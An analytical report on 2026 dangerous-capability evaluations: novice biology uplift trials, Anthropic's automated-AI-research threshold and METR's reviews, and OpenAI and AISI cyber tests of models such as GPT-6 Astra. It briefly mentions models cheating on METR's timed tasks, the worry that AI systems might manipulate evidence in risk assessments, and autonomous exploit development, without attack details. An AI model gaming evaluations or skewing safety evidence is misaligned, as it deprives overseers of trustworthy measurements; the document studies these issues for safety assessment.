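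Hong and colleagues calculated from the control group's actual success rate that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is therefore only weak evidence that the odds did not double.

The number of people needed in each group, *n*, comes from a standard formula:

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

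Here *p*₁ is the success rate without models and *p*₂ the rate with them. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, *z*₁ is 1.645, and for 80% power, *z*₂ is 0.842. Detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% would require 6.18 × 0.176 ÷ 0.00436, or about 250 people in each group. That is more than three times the size of the actual trial. Detecting an increase of 1.42 times, the pooled estimate for a typical task, would require about 1,200 people in each group (author's calculations).

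Few organisations could supervise 2,400 novices in a laboratory for eight weeks. The main obstacle may be staffing rather than money. According to GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* (randomised controlled trial), the field mostly lacks people who can run such studies, especially good operations staff.

A cheaper solution is to choose outcomes that more people reach. Measuring intermediate steps provides far more information per participant than measuring whether they finish a sequence that one person in 17 completes. But someone who gets further and still fails has not made anything, so a developer would have to judge how much partial progress matters.

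### Why 2.62 can't be compared with 2.8

The upper limits for the core sequence and for a typical task are both 2.62, just under the 2.8 uplift that Anthropic had treated as the top of the acceptable range in its planning trial for Claude Opus 4. But 2.62 and 2.8 measure different things, so the laboratory trial does not show that the models of mid-2025 met Anthropic's standard.

Anthropic's ratio compared average scores for written plans, while Hong and colleagues compared the percentages of people who succeeded at a physical task. Anthropic's trial had no successes to compare by that stricter measure, because every plan contained a critical error.

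A ratio for one task also differs from a ratio for a whole project. If models made success 1.42 times as likely on each of three independent tasks, completing all three would be 1.42³, or about 2.9, times as likely (author's calculation). The pooled estimate for the trial's three-task sequence was only 1.32, which shows no sign of this multiplication. However, with so few completions, the trial could hardly have detected it.

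Easy tasks also limit how high the ratio can go. More than half of the internet group completed the cell culture task, so even if everyone with a model had succeeded, the ratio would have been only 1.8. Finally, Anthropic's 2.8 was meant for a real attempt to acquire a weapon, with obstacles that the laboratory trial left out.

### Much larger gains at a computer

The results were very different for biology tasks done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of these problems. The participants used models of much the same generation as those in Active Site's trial, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and had up to 13 hours for the longest problems.

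Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is a ratio of odds (right answers divided by wrong ones). Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a roughly 3.5-fold increase. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 27.7% and those without scored 5.1%, compared with about 22% for expert virologists.

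Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. This probably overstates how well the novices did relative to the experts, who had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Only ten of the 57 participants did all the written and multiple-choice work, switching between having a model and not having one, while the other 47 did programming tasks. Still, the difference between having a model and not having one was large and appeared on seven of the eight sets.

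On the eighth, a long virology task, the group with models did slightly worse, at 53.4% against 58.2%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this happened because they had given everyone the key scientific paper. If so, models help novices largely by finding the right information, and help less when someone has already supplied it. This explanation is tentative because the researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

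Models working alone often beat the novices who used them. On a set of molecular biology questions, a model alone reached 49.2%, while novices with models averaged 25.3%. Many novices would have scored higher by submitting a good model's answers unchanged. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test on which people using models outperformed the best model alone.

These scores help explain why the laboratory result surprised so many people. A developer who looked only at the computer tasks would have expected novices to gain a great deal, but novices using similar models in a real laboratory gained perhaps 40% on a typical task, and possibly nothing.

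### A pilot with ten people

A smaller study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States also used a real laboratory. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees without laboratory experience to carry out a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's o1 model.

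On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model finished, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. If the model made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap in its favour at least as large as the first about 26% of the time, and one at least as large as the second about half the time (author's calculation). Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which would tend to make the two groups' results more alike. The results are therefore almost no evidence of how much the model helped.

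The researchers' observations were more useful. An earlier version of the study used a model with vision and voice, which repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. The later model did not make this mistake, but its answers were so long that they slowed people down. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that studies like theirs should describe how uplift happens and stop aiming for statistical significance, because people vary too much and the groups will always be small.

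They are right that a small study should record more than who passed. But random assignment is meant to deal with differences between people, and a developer deciding whether a model has reached a threshold needs to know how large the effect is. Their more practical suggestion is to split a procedure into segments and have everyone attempt each one, even if they failed the one before. In the Active Site trial, people had to succeed at cell culture before starting one of the other core tasks, so failing at cell culture also removed them from the comparison on that task.

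### Which way each limit pushes the estimate

When few participants succeed, the estimate of uplift is noisy but not biased. "No significant difference" is then the likely result whatever the true effect, so people who read it as "no effect" will tend to underestimate uplift. A task that is too easy does bias the estimate, by pushing the ratio towards 1. Romero-Severson and colleagues thought their procedure had this problem.

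Participants' inexperience with models probably lowered the Active Site trial's estimate of how much models help. Of the participants given models, 40% never uploaded a picture of their work, so the models could not check how their cells looked. Someone who had spent a year learning to question models and catch their mistakes would presumably get more out of them. Participants who used the models more did not clearly do better at cell culture, which is some evidence against this. But people who are stuck also ask more questions, which could hide a real benefit.

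The volunteers also differed from attackers. The trial didn't let them work for longer than eight weeks, study at home or ask an expert for advice, but a determined attacker could do all three. That would raise the chance of success with or without a model, so the ratio between the two success rates might not change much. The volunteers were also probably more able than average. They scored about 115 on a reasoning test with a norm of 100, and people with higher scores were more likely to succeed at cell culture. If able people are better at using a model's advice, the trial overstates what a typical novice would gain.

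The definition of a novice also matters. For biology, Gupta and colleagues accepted only people who had passed at least one college course in the life sciences but had not completed a degree in the field. Active Site set an upper limit on experience but no lower limit. Neither study covers trained biologists, who could be more dangerous with a model's help. GovAI recommends that researchers start piloting trials with trained biologists, though it expects these trials to be much harder to run.

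Harmless stand-in tasks could bias the estimate either way. The internet has many good videos about common laboratory methods, which help the control group. If a rarer and more dangerous procedure lacked such videos, the trial would understate uplift for it. But models learn largely from public text, so they may also be worse at procedures that few people have written about, in which case the trial would overstate uplift.

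A real attacker would first have to find the space, equipment and materials that the trial supplied. If most novices would fail at that stage with or without a model, the trial overstates how much a model raises the chance of a finished weapon. It understates that effect if a model is especially good at planning purchases and setting up a workspace. Hong and colleagues also broke the workflow into separate tasks and simplified some of them, so no participant had to complete the whole workflow.

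Secrecy mostly affects which results the public sees. Researchers have little reason to worry about publishing a finding that models gave little help, but they have good reason to withhold details if a model helped a great deal. If they often withhold such details, the public record will make models look safer than they are.

If models are improving, a delay in publishing makes a trial's estimate too low for current models. The Active Site trial ended in August 2025, and by the time its results came out six months later, all three companies had released newer models. Anthropic was already selling Opus 4.6 when it cited the trial that month in explaining its policy rewrite. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that current models could do.

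Delay and users' lack of practice are the limits most likely to make the trial understate the uplift from today's models. The strongest reason to think it overstates the danger of an actual attack is that participants were given a laboratory. Nobody has measured the size of any of these effects, and GovAI acknowledges that it isn't yet known whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real-world effects.

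Laboratory uplift is also only one part of the risk. In a companion study, Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. The participants' forecasts of biological risk moved much closer together after they saw the trial's results and each other's answers. An inconclusive trial can apparently still narrow a disagreement, although some of the convergence may have come from seeing each other's answers.

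### Whether hands-on skill is the real barrier

Many biologists doubt that a text-based model could ever turn a novice into a competent laboratory worker. They point to tacit knowledge, such as how healthy cells look or how to keep a sample free of contamination. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that skill is often a bigger obstacle than knowledge for an untrained person. In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, the virologist Michael Imperiale says that making a virus is much more complicated than putting genetic material into cells. According to the article, nobody can learn from a textbook alone how to work out why a delicate experiment failed and fix it.

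The trial considerably supports these sceptics. The internet group could look up published methods and watch experts demonstrate them, yet 93% of the group failed to complete the core sequence. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which suggests people needed to see the work done. Between weeks two and eight, people with models became less confident that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

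But the pattern across the tasks doesn't fit the theory very well. Cell culture is a standard example of work that depends on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the novices without a model taught themselves to do it. Hong and colleagues write that this success rate was much higher than anticipated, although they had assumed 53% when planning the trial, which is very close to the result. Models also seemed to help more with cell culture than with any other task.

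The models did worse on a core task that depended more on choosing the right materials and analysing genetic sequences. People with models requested materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups requested the *correct* materials at similar rates. The models often recommended the wrong ones. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told the Hindustan Times that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

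In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and the think-tank RAND published a closer analysis of the participants' conversations with the models, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). They found that the models had often given incorrect advice, and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. They also reported that models' lab advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026, and contrasted an older model that recommended the wrong materials and method with a newer one that got both right.

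This is the best available reply to the sceptics because it identifies an obstacle that better models could remove, but it does not show that removing the obstacle would be enough. A novice with correct advice might still contaminate the cells or fail to notice a detail that the model needed. The internet group's poor results suggest that access to correct instructions may not be enough, although that group had to find them among many irrelevant ones, which a good model would do for them.

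A trial could separate the two explanations by giving a third group expert-checked written instructions. If novices in that group still failed, hands-on skill would be the main barrier, and more accurate models would add little. If most of them succeeded, bad advice would largely explain the weak results of 2025, and those results would provide little evidence about models that give good advice.

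### No published laboratory trial with 2026 models

Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial in which novices used models released in 2026. Gupta and colleagues published a study in July 2026, but it covered only written plans. The early trial results that Google DeepMind considered for Gemini 3 Pro probably came from the Active Site trial itself.

The newest evidence mostly concerns models working alone. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, also from November 2026, introduced 100 routine tasks in which a model has to interpret raw experimental data, including failed experiments and unclear images. This is closer to laboratory work than a factual quiz is, and OpenAI reports improvements from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. However, the model starts with data somebody has already collected, so the tasks can't show whether a novice would have collected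 it properly.

Zhang and colleagues' results are a reason to be cautious about both trusting and dismissing such scores. Models alone did better than the people using them, so a high score may exaggerate what a novice could achieve. But that gap could shrink as people learn to use models well, which would increase uplift even if the models stayed the same.

GovAI proposes regular trials, ideally one every six months, so that companies can check their quick tests against what people can actually do. On that schedule, at least two more trials would have followed the first by November 2026. Instead, developers had to judge models such as GPT-6 Astra using one completed trial of much older models, newer written exercises and their own estimates of how far the technology had advanced.

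## Automated AI research: a threshold approached by degrees

Developers can test for automated AI research more directly than they can test for dangerous capabilities in biology. They do AI research every day, so they don't need a stand-in such as a harmless microbe or a group of volunteers. Anthropic's researchers use Claude in their own projects, and the company can track how fast its models improve. Even so, Anthropic was unsure for much of 2026 whether it had reached its threshold. When it decided in November that it had, it cited the models it expected to build rather than the ones it already had.

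### Why AI research has a threshold

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 because it worried that a model able to advance AI development significantly could bring changes too rapid and unpredictable to evaluate in time. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), faster AI research could by itself make all the other threats in the policy develop very quickly. In the underlying process, which researchers call recursive self-improvement (RSI), AI helps build better AI, which then helps even more.

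Faster progress would also make the tests less useful. Slow studies such as Active Site's laboratory trial already describe outdated models by the time the studies are published, and if the pace of AI progress doubled, their results would go out of date twice as fast. By then AI systems might be doing much of the research behind risk assessments, so Anthropic wants evaluators to consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

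### From replacing a researcher to doubling the pace

In March 2025 Anthropic split the threshold into two levels. A model would reach the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic", and the higher one if it dramatically increased the rate at which models improve through more computing power and better methods. Because the lower level described a job, evaluators could give a model tasks from that job before release and ask the people who do it whether the model could manage the rest.

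Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from February, defined the new threshold by speed instead, as a model that "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". A model might do this by helping all employees, even if it couldn't replace any of them. But replacing every junior researcher might barely change the pace if junior work wasn't what limited research.

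Readers noticed that "progress" could mean either how fast AI capabilities improve overall or how much each researcher gets done. These readings differ greatly. In version 3.1 of the policy, from April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it meant overall capabilities. It didn't consider this a significant change, and it may have intended that meaning all along.

An example in version 3.4 shows the difference. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, models advance by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Two normal years' progress in one year would be a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. To reach that while computing power still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one (author's calculation).

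Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, puts the necessary increase in algorithmic progress at two to three times the normal pace. She works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and computing power matter equally:

pace of discovery ∝ √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

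With the same computing power, researchers must get 4 to 9 times as much done for discoveries to come two to three times as fast. After several months at the faster pace the easy ideas run out, and Cotra thinks researchers may then need to get about 10 times as much done. So a company whose researchers had become twice as productive would have met the threshold on one reading of version 3.0 but would be far from it under version 3.1.

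Anthropic revised the definition again in July 2026 to exclude cases where AI progress would have slowed down but AI tools keep it at a constant pace. The tools would be making a dramatic difference, but nothing would suggest that progress was about to take off. Anthropic conceded that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

| In force from | What counts as crossing | What evaluators have to find out |
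|---|---|---|
| March 2025 (lower level) | A model can fully replace an entry-level remote researcher | Whether one model can do one job |
| February 2026 | A model could fit two years of past progress into one | How much faster research could go with the model |
| April 2026 | The same, with progress defined as overall capabilities | How fast models improve, not how productive researchers are |
| July 2026 | Progress at double the earlier pace, plausibly due to automation and likely to speed up further; or models that could replace all research staff at up to five times the cost | Whether the whole company is speeding up, why, and whether it will continue |

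The threshold was first defined by what a model could do, but it now depends mostly on a company's rate of progress, which nobody can establish by giving a new model a set of tasks. The July wording does leave room for precaution, because Anthropic can act if it "expects" a doubling it hasn't yet observed, and automation only has to be a plausible explanation. The company can therefore declare the threshold met even if it is unsure of the cause, though doubt about the size of the speed-up might stop it.

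### When the tests ran out

In May 2025, Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4 with a set of automated research tasks and a survey of its own staff. One task, from METR, was to remove duplicates from a dataset. Anthropic considered it saturated and no longer valid for ruling the capability out, and acknowledged that there was no "bright line" to test against.

By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had "roughly reached" the scores below which Anthropic could rule out the lower level without other evidence. The company cleared the model mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of them believed that Opus 4.6 could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering job, even with tools likely to arrive soon.

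Sixteen people is a small sample. If they were a random selection of staff, up to 17% of their colleagues could have disagreed with them (author's calculation, at 95% confidence). The question was also crude, because respondents would give the same answer for a model that did nine-tenths of a junior researcher's job as for one that did a tenth of it. And some respondents thought Opus 4.6 could already do the job with powerful enough scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. Anthropic had some evidence for this, as an experimental scaffold more than doubled the model's performance on one automated test.

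In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report, which also relied on a staff survey, did not adequately support its conclusion. It thought the survey gave "little evidence" about the level of risk because of the small sample, the wording of the questions and the known difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. Outsiders could not check much of the remaining evidence because, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes, the report relied substantially on internal tests and monitoring that Anthropic had not published.

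Anthropic had anticipated this difficulty. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. Its policy required one only once a model crossed the entry-level threshold, but Anthropic decided to write the reports anyway so that it wouldn't have to depend on a subjective judgment about whether a model had crossed it. It had taken the same approach with the biology safeguards for Opus 4, though a report takes much less work than a new set of safeguards. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February, and two weeks later version 3.0 of the policy dropped the threshold.

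### Estimates close to two

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic estimated the speed-up at "less than a factor of 2". METR, which had access to the unredacted report, calculated that Anthropic's private figures implied a factor of 1.97, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). That is less than 2, but nobody can measure the pace of AI progress to within 2%. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but called it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that they had not.

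In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Yet in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released the same month as the index, the company found no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the card's estimate as at least 1.5 times, and cites later estimates of about 1.7 and then 1.9. The increase to 1.9 came from adding unreleased models to the data, so part of the rise reflects which models the estimate included.

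On 5 November METR published the results of an 11-week investigation, for which Anthropic had provided internal test scores, data on training and interviews with staff. The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many tests. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that METR's overall best guess was a doubling in speed, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI.

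These figures are close to the threshold but don't settle whether it has been met, because both ranges include 2. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one (author's calculation). But under the policy, automation need only plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and 80% is surely substantial, so the doubt is about the size of the speed-up.

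Readers also have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about it.

Meanwhile, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to describe its risks to investors. In its first filing, on 26 October, it warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it told investors that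 it had determined that the threshold was met, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

In an article that credits a bot as co-author but quotes the filings directly, Zinner points out that the last two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's direction. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Its forecasts for future models are among the material that METR could not discuss. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that crosses this threshold, but the company has met the threshold without naming such a model. It says it is still "evaluating the implications".

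### Why the measures disagree

A model's share of the work is a poor measure of how much it speeds up research. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go at most 1.35 times as fast (author's calculation). The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, if Claude leads many projects that nobody would otherwise have done. Anthropic also used its own models to rate who led each piece of work, and they may overstate Claude's role. A constant bias couldn't explain a rise from under 1% to 26%, but it would make the 26% figure hard to interpret.

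Counting code has a similar problem. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued from a mathematical model that a large increase in code need not mean an equal increase in research, though some of his colleagues disagree. Suppose researchers spend half their time on code and half on everything else, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results, and every project needs a fixed amount of both. If coding took no time, they could finish at most twice as many projects. Any code beyond double the old amount would have to go into something less useful.

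Anthropic's staff reported that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, roughly double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Cotra notes that this fits well with her estimate of about 10. But the agreement is only weak support for either number, because her estimate assumes that progress has doubled, and the staff figure comes from informal Slack polls and interviews, which have many of the weaknesses METR criticised in May.

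METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR got 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every four months, roughly the recent pace, the choice of scoring rule changes the result as much as a year and a half of progress would (author's calculation). METR had also warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The measure can still show that models handle much longer tasks than they did in 2024, but it can't distinguish a doubled pace of progress from a slightly slower one.

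Test scores also arrive late, because after researchers find a better method, the company must train a model with it before anyone can test the result. The three unreleased models in METR's data finished training between July and October 2026, so the public will see their effect even later.

### Fast progress or the old trend

Cotra reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year. thezvi reaches a similar conclusion and stresses that METR saw no major bottleneck ahead, although Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. OpenAI made a comparable claim about its own work in September, when it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", and it aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. But "intern" is OpenAI's own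 term, OpenAI did the measuring itself, and people still had to step in on more than half of the tasks of four to eight hours that its agents completed successfully.

The writer Ramez Naam took the opposite view that month in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, arguing that OpenAI's models had made no clear progress on tests drawn from real research work. thezvi grants that someone looking only at released models could see an unchanged trend apart from one jump with the Mythos generation. The best evidence against that argument comes from Anthropic's unreleased models, and METR published its analysis of them after Naam wrote.

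They don't answer it completely. METR's estimate applies to tasks that are easy to measure, and the index behind it is Anthropic's own version, which may overstate the abilities of models that the company has tuned for similar tests. A real acceleration at Anthropic now seems more likely than not. On the public evidence, the chance that it amounts to a doubling is close to even, and the forecast that it will continue depends largely on material that outsiders can't see.

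### What would settle it

The clearest proof would be an estimate whose whole range lies above 2, from several new models in a row, with the effects of computing power and hiring removed. If an estimate of 2.5 had a range as wide as METR's in relative terms, that range would still reach just below 2. So even if Anthropic had been progressing at two and a half times the old pace since October 2025, a full year of scores would barely have proved it. At 2.2 times the old pace, proof would take nearly two years, if new models keep coming at the same rate and the scores stay equally noisy (author's calculations). Review adds further delay, as METR's verdict on the models of 15 July came out sixteen weeks later.

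A return to the old trend over the next two or three models would be good evidence to the contrary and would suggest that the November determination was a false alarm. Anthropic could get a partial answer sooner by randomly assigning research projects to teams with and without its best model. This would replace the polls with a measurement of productivity within weeks, but someone would still need a model like Cotra's to estimate overall progress from productivity.

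The policy's other route, models that could replace the entire research staff, can be tested more directly by letting the models build the next generation alone and seeing how good it is. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to this level. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company doesn't currently expect to be able to safely let Claude build the next generation without meaningful human oversight.

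## Cyber capability in 2026: a case in which the evidence became clear

OpenAI took less than a month to settle whether a model had dangerous hacking capability, while developers have left the equivalent question in biology open for years. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra was at the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 1 September it announced that it believed Astra was. Between those dates, Astra had broken into real, well-protected software in a laboratory without human guidance, a test that has no equivalent in biology.

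### February: High as a precaution

In November 2025 OpenAI judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model, was below its High threshold for cybersecurity capability, but it expected models to cross that threshold "in the near future". On 5 February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) defines High as the ability to remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations. A model could do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or by automating the work of finding and exploiting software flaws that matter in real operations.

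The designation was precautionary, like the one for ChatGPT agent in biology. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached High, but could not rule it out. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was less careful, writing on X that it was the first model that "hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026).

OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and found that all of them required three skills: finding advanced exploits (working ways to use a flaw), carrying out an attack from start to finish, and doing so consistently. It chose a test for each skill and set a "canary" threshold on each. These were rule-out evaluations, since a model could pass all three and still fall short of High. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass them all.

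It outscored its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on some tests but not all. The two models did equally well on professional hacking puzzles. OpenAI had kept the older model below High because it wasn't consistent enough, but the new model scored only slightly higher on the test of consistency, with 90% against 87%, a difference of about three attempts out of 102 (author's calculation).

The clearest improvement was on OpenAI's cyber range, a set of simulated networks, where GPT-5.3-Codex solved 12 of 15 scenarios, up from 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI gave the model 16 attempts at each scenario and, as in Google DeepMind's hacking tests, a single success counted as solving it, so the range was a poor measure of reliability.

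Tests by Irregular, a security company that evaluates models for OpenAI, also gave mixed results. GPT-5.3-Codex did better than GPT-5.2-Codex at simulated network attacks but slightly worse at finding and exploiting flaws. It solved none of Irregular's long attack scenarios. On this evidence, "cannot rule out" was accurate.

### August and September: from doubt to a finding

OpenAI's framework has two definitions of Critical in cybersecurity, and a model that meets either one is at that level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives both:

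- The model can find previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems, and develop working exploits of all severity levels for them, without human intervention.
- The model can devise and carry out new strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets when someone gives it only a high-level goal.

The August announcement followed a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments. OpenAI called the results preliminary and published no scores.

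The September finding was affirmative. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that "we now believe Astra meets" the threshold. The system card two days later uses "meets" for cybersecurity but only "precautionarily treated" for biology.

The best evidence came from work that OpenAI's security experts supervised. They gave Astra a goal, ordinary research tools and the source code of a widely used browser, and were not allowed to offer ideas or steer its research. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack that used previously unknown flaws. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the official release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release. It succeeded in another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra started from an ordinary user's account on a hardened operating system and gained full control of the system within 12 hours.

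These are close to ideal rule-in evaluations, because a harmless model would almost surely fail them. Doubts about elicitation also matter much less when a model passes than when it fails. Better prompts might have made Astra faster, but it had already passed without them.

The automated scores are weaker evidence. Astra scored 100% on a public test of known browser flaws, but OpenAI suspected that some of the answers were in its training data. In one case, Astra couldn't exploit the assigned flaw and succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on these than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws during the test.

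Irregular's tests only partly support the finding. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges that involved real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found serious flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI doesn't explain how to reconcile this with its own experts' results. Irregular ran its tests without internet access, while OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, which may account for some of the difference. OpenAI and Irregular may also have meant different things by "hardened". OpenAI's definition requires success against "many" such systems, but OpenAI described only two in detail. It's reasonable to doubt that Astra fully met the definition, but hard to doubt that it could find and exploit serious new flaws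 by itself.

### A government's tests

Outside evidence came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models from several companies. One of its test ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploration to full takeover. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April, estimates that the attack would take people 20 hours. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

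On 1 December, AISI published results for Zero Energy, a much harder range. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a route for the model to find.

| Range | Model | Results published (2026) | Attempts completed | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 of 10 | 16 of 32 |
| | Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 |
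| | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 | Not stated |
| | GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 | Not stated |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 3 of 10 | Not stated |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December | None | Not stated |
| | GPT-6 Astra | December | 11 of 11 | Not stated |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 12 of 12 | Not stated |

Some of these differences could be luck. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at The Last Ones, the newer one would still do this much better about 18% of the time (author's calculation). But the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, which the earlier one did not.

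The Zero Energy results are much less likely to be due to chance. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, which gives 95% confidence that it succeeds at least 78% of the time under the same conditions (author's calculation). Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault.

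AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) is also relevant to the second definition of Critical. The models got an objective but no instructions on how to reach it, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that they devised new techniques. This closely resembles devising a new strategy against a hardened target from a high-level goal. The result independently supports OpenAI's September finding, but it came three months after the company released Astra.

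### A trend that ran off the scale

AISI also estimates how fast cyber ability is growing. It measures a time horizon like METR's, but for cyber tasks and at a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon doubled every 8 months, which means growth by a factor of about 2.8 a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or a factor of about 5.9 a year (annual figures are the author's calculations).

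Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, said it was unclear whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

The 4.7-month estimate is fairly robust, because leaving out any one model changes it only to between 4.1 and 5 months. There is also good evidence that the newest models beat the trend, but nobody knows by how much. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest of which took 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI also capped how much text each model could process, which understated what the models could do. Without the cap, they succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a figure.

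### Why hacking is easier to test than weapon-making

Cyber tests saturate, as biology tests do, and by September OpenAI had retired two of the three cyber tests it had used in February. But when a cyber test saturates, its designers can build a harder one that is closer to a real attack, and eventually one that is a real attack on real software in a closed laboratory. An exploit that works in the laboratory on the official version of a browser should work on the same version elsewhere. Biologists can't take the equivalent last step, because it would mean making a biological weapon.

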